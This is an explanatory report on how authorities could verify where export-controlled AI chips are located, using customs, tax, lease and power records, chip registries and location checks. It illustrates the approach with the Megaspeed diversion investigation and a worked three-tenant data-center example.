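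Serial numbers can be false too. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against three people linked to a server manufacturer. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the defendants allegedly helped it pose as the end user. They also allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to show the manufacturer's auditors, and reused some, with replacement serial labels, for a US government inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent, but the allegations are still a good reason for inspectors to turn on a sample of machines and query the chips instead of reading the labels.

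### The rack in Shanghai

A genuine serial number can help identify export-controlled hardware, as Bloomberg showed in November 2026. Its reporters reviewed loan filings from a Chinese bank, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). In one filing, Shanghai Shuoyao had offered computer hardware in a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The serial number identified the hardware as a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shipping these chips to China has always required a US license.

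Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Three days after the report, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It declined to name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample. Both that article and EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) mention a license. So the chips seem to have left the factory with permission, and the seller had its customer's written promise not to divert them.

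A borrower gave a Chinese lender the serial number of a real rack, and the company that built the rack says it went to Malaysia. No public evidence shows who moved it or when, or whether the Malaysian customer knew. The loan filing also doesn't show that anyone saw the rack. A dishonest borrower could have copied the serial number of a rack it did not have, although a lender about to advance $14 million would have had good reason to check.

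The case suggests that the manufacturer's records are the most useful trade records for a verifier. Once Gigabyte had a serial number, it found the customer within days. But it apparently had no way to notice on its own that the rack had left Malaysia. A lender's list of collateral exposed the move almost a year after the shipment.

### Machines that never cross a border

Customs has no record of chips that stay in the country where they were made, such as the Chinese-made AI chips that Huawei sells to Chinese data centers. For these chips, a verifier would have to rely on the factory's output figures.

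Customs also does not track a machine after import. If CoreWeave moved servers from Denton to Ellendale, customs would have no record of it. Nor would it record a move from Ireland to Germany, because goods already in free circulation cross the EU's internal borders without a customs declaration. Leased servers may also change users without leaving the country, since the leasing firm can rent them to another customer when, for example, a two-year lease ends.

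The import record therefore gets less accurate every year. Suppose that one server in ten moves to a new site or a new owner each year. After three years, 27% of the servers would have moved at least once, and an inspector who relied on the original entries would look for them in the wrong place. (The one-in-ten rate is only for illustration, and the real rate for AI servers may be quite different.)

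### Virginia's tax records

Tax offices may have records of some machines that customs has lost track of. Virginia, the largest data center market in the United States, has two taxes that produce records of equipment after it arrives.

The first is a local property tax on business equipment. Each year, companies tell the county what equipment they had there on January 1, usually with its original cost and year of purchase. They commonly list leased equipment separately, with the owner's name. The filing is close to a small declaration of hardware. The companies that own or use the equipment must file, so a colocation tenant reports its own servers, whether or not they were imported.

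The return gives the equipment's cost but not necessarily its model, so $30 million of equipment might be 758 H100s, a smaller number of newer chips, or several thousand ordinary servers. Machines that arrive on January 2 do not appear until the following year's return. State law also bars tax officials from disclosing what companies file, so a verifier would need an exception.

The tax gives companies a reason not to report all their machines. Loudoun County, which has most of Virginia's data centers, values new computer equipment at about half its cost and taxes that value at roughly 4% a year. The owner of the 758 H100s would owe about $600,000 in tax for the first year.

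The second record comes from Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. As the law stood in 2025, an operator and its tenants could qualify together if they invested at least $150 million and created at least 50 well-paid jobs. They also had to sign an agreement with the state's development agency and report on their investment. At a tax rate of about 6%, the exemption on the same chips would be worth $1.8 million.

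The two taxes create opposite incentives for reporting equipment. A company saves property tax by listing too little equipment, but it has to disclose a purchase to claim the exemption on it. If a tenant claimed the exemption on $30 million of servers and then listed only $10 million for property tax, the county would have reason to ask why the figures differ. An authority checking a chip declaration could compare it with both figures.

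Someone hiding chips would avoid this check by paying the sales tax and filing nothing with the county. The records also depend on local tax policy. For example, New York does not tax business equipment as property, so no property tax return would list the servers at Lake Mariner. Tax records could fill part of the gap in places that have them, mainly for tenants that are already fairly honest. They would be much more useful if the forms had fields for the chip model and quantity.

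### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would deal with the problem more directly by keeping one record for each chip and updating it whenever the chip moved. The chip company would create the record. The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, and whoever installed the chip would add the address and data hall. The owner would reconfirm the record every year.

A chip registry would have a manageable number of entries. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, while the United States alone registers well over 200 million motor vehicles. Under the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, authorities would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. Most of the proposals they compared include a registry, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. This omission is surprising, because a smuggler would not report the transfer.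 In a case like the one alleged against Lui, the registry would have continued to list the servers as being in Malaysia.

Location checks are meant to detect chips that are not where they are registered. In the simplest kind, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them. This could have shown that a rack registered in Malaysia was in Shanghai, if somebody had connected it to the network. It could not distinguish between two halls in Johor, so the operator or an inspector would still have to confirm a tenant's cage number.

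The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with the techniques available at enactment.

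The department would need to choose only one of several mechanisms, which include location signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. For colocation, an audit would be more informative than location signals because the auditor would have to enter the cage and count the hardware.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with enough warning could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The charges involving dummy servers make this a serious concern, since a company could also use the time to fill the racks with fakes.

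The industry disagrees about whether location signals would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America: *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

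The bill is one of three on chip security that senators have considered adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The measures were not yet law on December 7, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export-control legislation as part of the defense bill.

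If Congress enacted the March text in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to exported chips and to transfers within foreign countries, so it would not cover a server moved from one American colocation building to another. An international agreement would need a registry that covered those moves too.

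## Using the records together: the Megaspeed case and a worked example

No such registry existed when Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies. Reporters and investigators have had to work from customs entries, leases, notices to lenders and site visits, so the case is a fair test of what those records can establish together.

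### How the chips came in

According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company that split it off in 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, took full ownership that November. Nvidia made Megaspeed a cloud partner four days after the sale, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and by November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times that amount.

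The source of the money is mostly unknown. According to Liang, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If Apex helped pay for servers, it may have a list of them, as other equipment lenders do.

Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. The New York Times found the shipments in data from ImportGenius. Most came from Aivres, a California company that corporate records link to Inspur, a Chinese firm on the Entity List. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is a US company.

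One of these entries is more detailed than most customs entries and includes the server model and the chip, Nvidia's H800. It records that Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million worth of servers by air from Los Angeles on June 27, 2024. At about $281,000 per server, the price in the Greg Lui case, that would be about 90 servers with 720 chips in total. The goods code was 8471.80, a category for miscellaneous computer units, so an analyst who searched only for processing units would have missed the entry. The importer's address was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign, so it would not have led a verifier to the chips.

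The H800 is a little odd as a choice of chip. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers before the United States restricted it in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Speedmatrix may have wanted it for Chinese customers, or the seller may have been clearing old stock.

A larger total comes from customs records covering Malaysia and Indonesia, which a different data company, Big Trade Data, compiled. Bloomberg used them to count at least $4.6 billion of imports and 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). That is about $34,000 per chip, which is plausible for chips sold in complete servers. The totals differ partly because they cover different countries and periods. Still, an authority that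 searched one database for Speedmatrix alone would have found less than half of the group's imports.

Nvidia's sales records would not have been enough either. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, so its records might show a sale to Aivres and nothing about Speedmatrix. But Nvidia knew Megaspeed as a partner, and its compliance staff had examined the company's ownership and concluded that it was Singaporean.

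### Leases for 86 megawatts

Megaspeed leased 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, and Speedmatrix leased another 18 from DayOne, a larger operator. The combined 86.4 megawatts could power about 67,800 H100s, based on the rated power of an H100 server. If all 136,000 imported chips were H100s, they would need about 173 megawatts. The real figure would be higher because more than half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, which uses more power per chip.

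So the two leases could have powered at most half of the imports. This doesn't show that the rest went to China, because Megaspeed also had data centers in Indonesia and may have rented from other Malaysian landlords, and the leases and the imports may not cover the same months. The shortfall would justify asking Megaspeed for a complete list of its sites. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data center capacity.

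Neither landlord could have found it from its own files. DayOne's tenant had power for about 14,100 H100s, which is unremarkable for a neocloud. Nothing public suggests that DayOne or Bridge knew how many chips the group was importing or the size of the other's lease. An official could have got the combined figure from a government register of leases, if the register listed Speedmatrix as Megaspeed's subsidiary.

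### Unopened boxes

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, Malaysia. Nvidia equipment there was still in its boxes, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. This worried officials because a smuggler can show inspectors a delivery and then ship it elsewhere.

The boxes may have an innocent explanation, since chips often arrive before a hall has enough power or cooling. To check, an inspector could have recorded the serial numbers on the boxes and returned three months later to query the installed chips. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so. US officials passed their concerns to Malaysia, Singapore and Nvidia, but the people who described the inspection said there was no conclusive evidence that chips had gone to China.

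The imports continued after the visit. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, according to Cryptopolitan. Compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule was due to begin that day, so any neocloud in the region, honest or not, had a reason to buy quickly.

By then several governments were investigating. Malaysian police had started an inquiry in April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), though the minister would not say whether they had found evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) recounts a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, according to which investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Commerce agents carried out a site check with Singaporean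 law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The published timeline does not include a chip count from that check.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the earlier average price, that would be roughly 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer models. Some may have been ordered before the listing, and distributors may have sold stock that Nvidia no longer controlled. A chip company's refusal to sell is therefore weak evidence that a customer has stopped receiving its chips.

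### Comparing the imports with the chips in place

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers. Customs records implied that it had imported more than 68,000 Blackwell chips, but Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of them, according to inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials.

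An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses as well as the data centers, and had confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the warehouse stock made up the difference. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia had said that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it had identified "substantially" all of them and planned another visit.

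Chips stored in the warehouses could account for the whole gap, but leaving that many idle would be expensive. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 60,000 idle chips would mean about $2.9 million a day in lost rent. A company might accept that if its new halls were late, which happens fairly often. Nvidia had also told The New York Times in October that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud", which fits what Nvidia's teams saw in the halls much better than it fits 136,000 chips.

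This comparison was between a customs total and a visitor's count, which is much less reliable than matching two lists of serial numbers. Epoch AI writes only that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall in the Malaysian data centers. Nvidia is best placed to match the chips individually, since it has their identity numbers and has been inside the buildings, but it also has an obvious interest in the result.

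Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census with serial numbers would be very useful if the firm gave it to investigators and let them test a sample. But the firm works for Megaspeed, and a count in late 2026 wouldn't show where the chips were in 2025.

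### The landlords and the blacklist

Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the US investigation began. The American banks that had lent against the site tightened their terms, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the machines.

The Malaysian government knew little from its own records. In mid-November 2026 its trade ministry described Speedmatrix as a data center tenant that had brought in its own servers and chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Importing AI chips required no permit, so the government had no license file to consult. Officials had visited the data centers, but the ministry said the visits were routine and did not amount to clearing the tenant.

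Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance US chips since July 2025. Most of Megaspeed's chips had arrived before then, so any that left the country quickly would not have needed one. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any. Customs will need export declarations for that, and a smuggler could have misdescribed the goods. (Gigabyte's unnamed customer for the rack in Shanghai was also Malaysian.)

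On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. They now need licenses for US-controlled goods, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred, and it found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed in the sources it reviewed. Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex is one of the seven, says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

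The next day, Malaysia's ministry said its investment agency would notify every data center operator in the country. The notice advises them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). An operator can follow this advice by searching its tenant list, without counting any chips.

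A search by name has limits, though, as two entries on the list show. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the ministry says it is an Indonesian company with no data center or tenancy in Malaysia. MSFusion, also listed, was a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2024, but a Cayman Islands company owned it by 2026. An operator that relied on a new ownership chart might miss the connection to Megaspeed that an old one could show.

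DayOne started contacting its lenders on November 24 and said it would end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days. The 18 megawatts were less than 1% of the roughly 2,300 megawatts DayOne had contracted. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, so keeping Speedmatrix could have cost it far more than the rent was worth. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) also links the decision to the blacklisting. So in both evictions the landlord was reacting to the US government, and nobody has reported that either landlord found anything suspicious in its data halls.

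Evicting a suspect tenant has a serious drawback for a verifier, because the chips leave a known address. But Malaysia could use the 90 days to have DayOne record the serial number of every Speedmatrix server as it leaves, as Equinix does with departing equipment, and to have an official query a sample of the chips before they are moved. As the ministry has described it, the notice includes neither measure.

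Lenders have reacted more broadly, halting about half of the financing deals for upcoming data center projects in Malaysia by mid-November, according to banking executives quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). That gives other landlords a strong motive to find out who their tenants are.

Malaysia also plans a law that would make data centers disclose their locations, operators, hyperscale customers, chip imports and electricity use. The law would put most of the relevant records in one office, but an operator couldn't supply its tenants' import figures by itself. Speedmatrix was a neocloud, not a hyperscale company, so a law worded that way might not have required DayOne to name it.

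### A building with three tenants

An official with all of those records would still have to decide what a mismatch means. Suppose a colocation building has three tenants and can supply 40 megawatts to their equipment. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 1.275 kilowatts per chip, which again comes from an H100 server's rated power.

| | Neocloud | Web-hosting company | AI developer |
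|---|---|---|---|
| Power in the lease | 20 MW | 12 MW | 8 MW |
| Declared hardware | 12,000 H100s | 15,000 ordinary servers, no AI chips | 5,000 H100s |
| Expected load | 15.3 MW | 6 to 9 MW | 6.4 MW |
| Highest reading on the operator's meter | 19 MW | 8.5 MW | 6.6 MW |
| AI chips in import records | 14,000 | None | 5,000 |

Nothing looks wrong from outside. The tenants together draw 34.1 megawatts, and with cooling and losses the utility's meter might read about 38. The neocloud is also within its lease, since 20 megawatts could power about 15,700 H100s.

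The neocloud's own figures don't match, however:

- Power: 19 − 15.3 = 3.7 megawatts more than the declared chips should need.
- Imports: 14,000 − 12,000 = 2,000 chips more than it declared.

The gap in chips and the gap in power may be unrelated, so together they don't show that the neocloud is running 2,000 undeclared chips in the hall. Those chips would use 2.55 megawatts, which would explain most of the extra power and leave 1.15 megawatts unexplained.

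The power the operator meters may also run cooling pumps, and the neocloud must have some storage and network equipment. If cooling and losses took a tenth of the 19 megawatts, and storage and networking took a tenth of the rest, the AI servers would be left with 15.4 megawatts. That is almost exactly what 12,000 H100s need, so there would be no gap. But if each server drew the measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts, even 14,000 chips would draw only 14.7 megawatts, and more of the power would be unexplained.

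The 2,000 chips could be spares, or new arrivals that were not due for declaration yet. The neocloud may have sold them or sent them to another site. If it returned faulty servers, customs may have counted the replacements as additional machines. An authority could separate the explanations like this:

| Possible explanation | What it could account for | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips running in the hall | All 2,000 chips and 2.55 MW | Count the servers and query a sample of the chips |
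| Storage and network equipment | About 1.7 to 1.9 MW | Rack readings and the tenant's equipment list |
| Cooling and losses on the same meter | About 1.9 MW | The operator's wiring plan, then a temporary meter |
| Spares or recent deliveries | Some or all of the chips | Visit the storeroom, open boxes and connect a sample |
| Chips at another site | Some or all of the chips | That site's declaration; query chips at both sites on the same day |
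| Chips sold or exported | Some or all of the chips | Invoice, payment, export permit and the buyer's declaration |
| Replacements for faulty servers | Some of the chips | The server maker's returns, by serial number |
| Errors in customs data | Some or all of the chips | The server maker's shipping list |

The server maker's shipping list is the best place to start because it is easy to get, doesn't alert the tenant, and may show that there were only ever 12,000 chips. If it confirms 14,000, the authority can ask the neocloud to explain the other 2,000 and then send an inspector to count the servers. At eight chips per server, the declaration implies 1,500 servers in the hall. If the inspector finds 1,750 and the chips respond correctly, the other 2,000 chips are there and the declaration was wrong, or at least late.

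The inspector might instead find exactly 1,500, which would support the declaration's entry for this hall. The extra power would then presumably be going to other equipment. But 250 servers would still be missing, and no further work in this building would find them. The Megaspeed investigation has been stuck at roughly this point. The authority would have to follow invoices and freight records to wherever the servers went next, possibly in a country that doesn't have to answer its questions.

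### A small cluster among 15,000 servers

The web-hosting company's figures are consistent. An ordinary server might draw 400 to 600 watts, so 15,000 of them should draw 6 to 9 megawatts, and the meter reads 8.5. But the company could also be hiding 758 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in the US remote-access rule. Those would draw about 0.97 megawatts, leaving about 500 watts for each ordinary server, which is still normal. The company could hide up to about 1,960 H100s before the reading became implausible.

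The meter would be more useful for detecting chips that arrived after it was installed. If the company's peak load normally varied by 5% from week to week, a sudden jump of more than about 0.43 megawatts, equivalent to about 330 H100s, would stand out. The company could still avoid a sudden jump by switching the chips on a few at a time.

Readings from individual racks would be of limited help. An AI server at its rated 10.2 kilowatts draws about as much power as twenty ordinary servers at 500 watts each. If the company replaced the twenty ordinary servers in each of 95 racks with one AI server, the rack readings would barely change. But it would then have 1,900 fewer ordinary servers than it declared, and anyone who counted them would notice.

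The AI servers are easier to detect here from import values than from power use. The 95 AI servers are only 0.6% of the company's machines, but at $281,000 each they would cost $26.7 million. If the 15,000 ordinary servers cost $10,000 each, the AI servers would account for 15% of the company's server spending. An analyst would probably spot them if the company imported them in its own name. If it bought them from a local distributor, they would not appear in its import records.

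An eight-chip AI server is much bigger than an ordinary one, so an inspector who walked every aisle would probably find 95 of them. If the company had disguised the cases, the inspector would have to open servers at random. The table gives the number of servers to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden machine, assuming the hidden machines are in addition to the 15,000.

| Hidden H100s | AI servers | Load | Share of the 8.5 MW reading | Servers to open |
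|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 250 | 2.55 MW | 30% | 180 |
| 758 | 95 | 0.97 MW | 11% | 470 |
| 96 | 12 | 0.12 MW | 1.4% | 3,300 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 MW | 0.2% | 11,600 |

Opening 470 servers is difficult but possible, while opening 11,600 would shut down the business. So the records work reasonably well for clusters of a thousand chips or more, become unreliable in the hundreds, and are nearly useless at the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 16 H100s. For clusters that small, an authority would have to get lucky or have either the manufacturers' lists of every chip sold or an employee willing to talk.

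### When every figure agrees

The lease, meter reading, import record and declaration for the AI developer in the third hall agree to within about 4%. Suppose an inspector has also counted the chips and found exactly 5,000. The authority then knows what hardware is in the hall, but not what the developer is doing with it. At the rate used earlier for 758 H100s, the developer could use these chips to repeat GPT-4's training in under four months, or spend the same time answering customers' questions. A fast meter might distinguish the two uses, but it would not show whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities or which data it had used.

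Those questions need separate checks on the workloads, and Baker and colleagues describe several. Security features in the chips could log what ran on them. Inspectors could record the data passing between chips, or repeat part of the declared work on trusted computers and use power readings to test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

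In an interview, a human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the company's clients were Chinese and that she had met few of its directors, most of whom were based in China. No lease, meter reading or customs entry would have shown that. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, according to Thairath Online, which US rules allowed at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, whether the same chips in the same hall need a license would depend on the customer.

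Ownership is just as hard to determine from the hardware. The New York Times notes that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia says the company has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from trade and corporate records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If the law firm finds all 136,000 chips in its census, it will have answered the smuggling accusation, but investigators will still have to establish whether Megaspeed could legally buy them.
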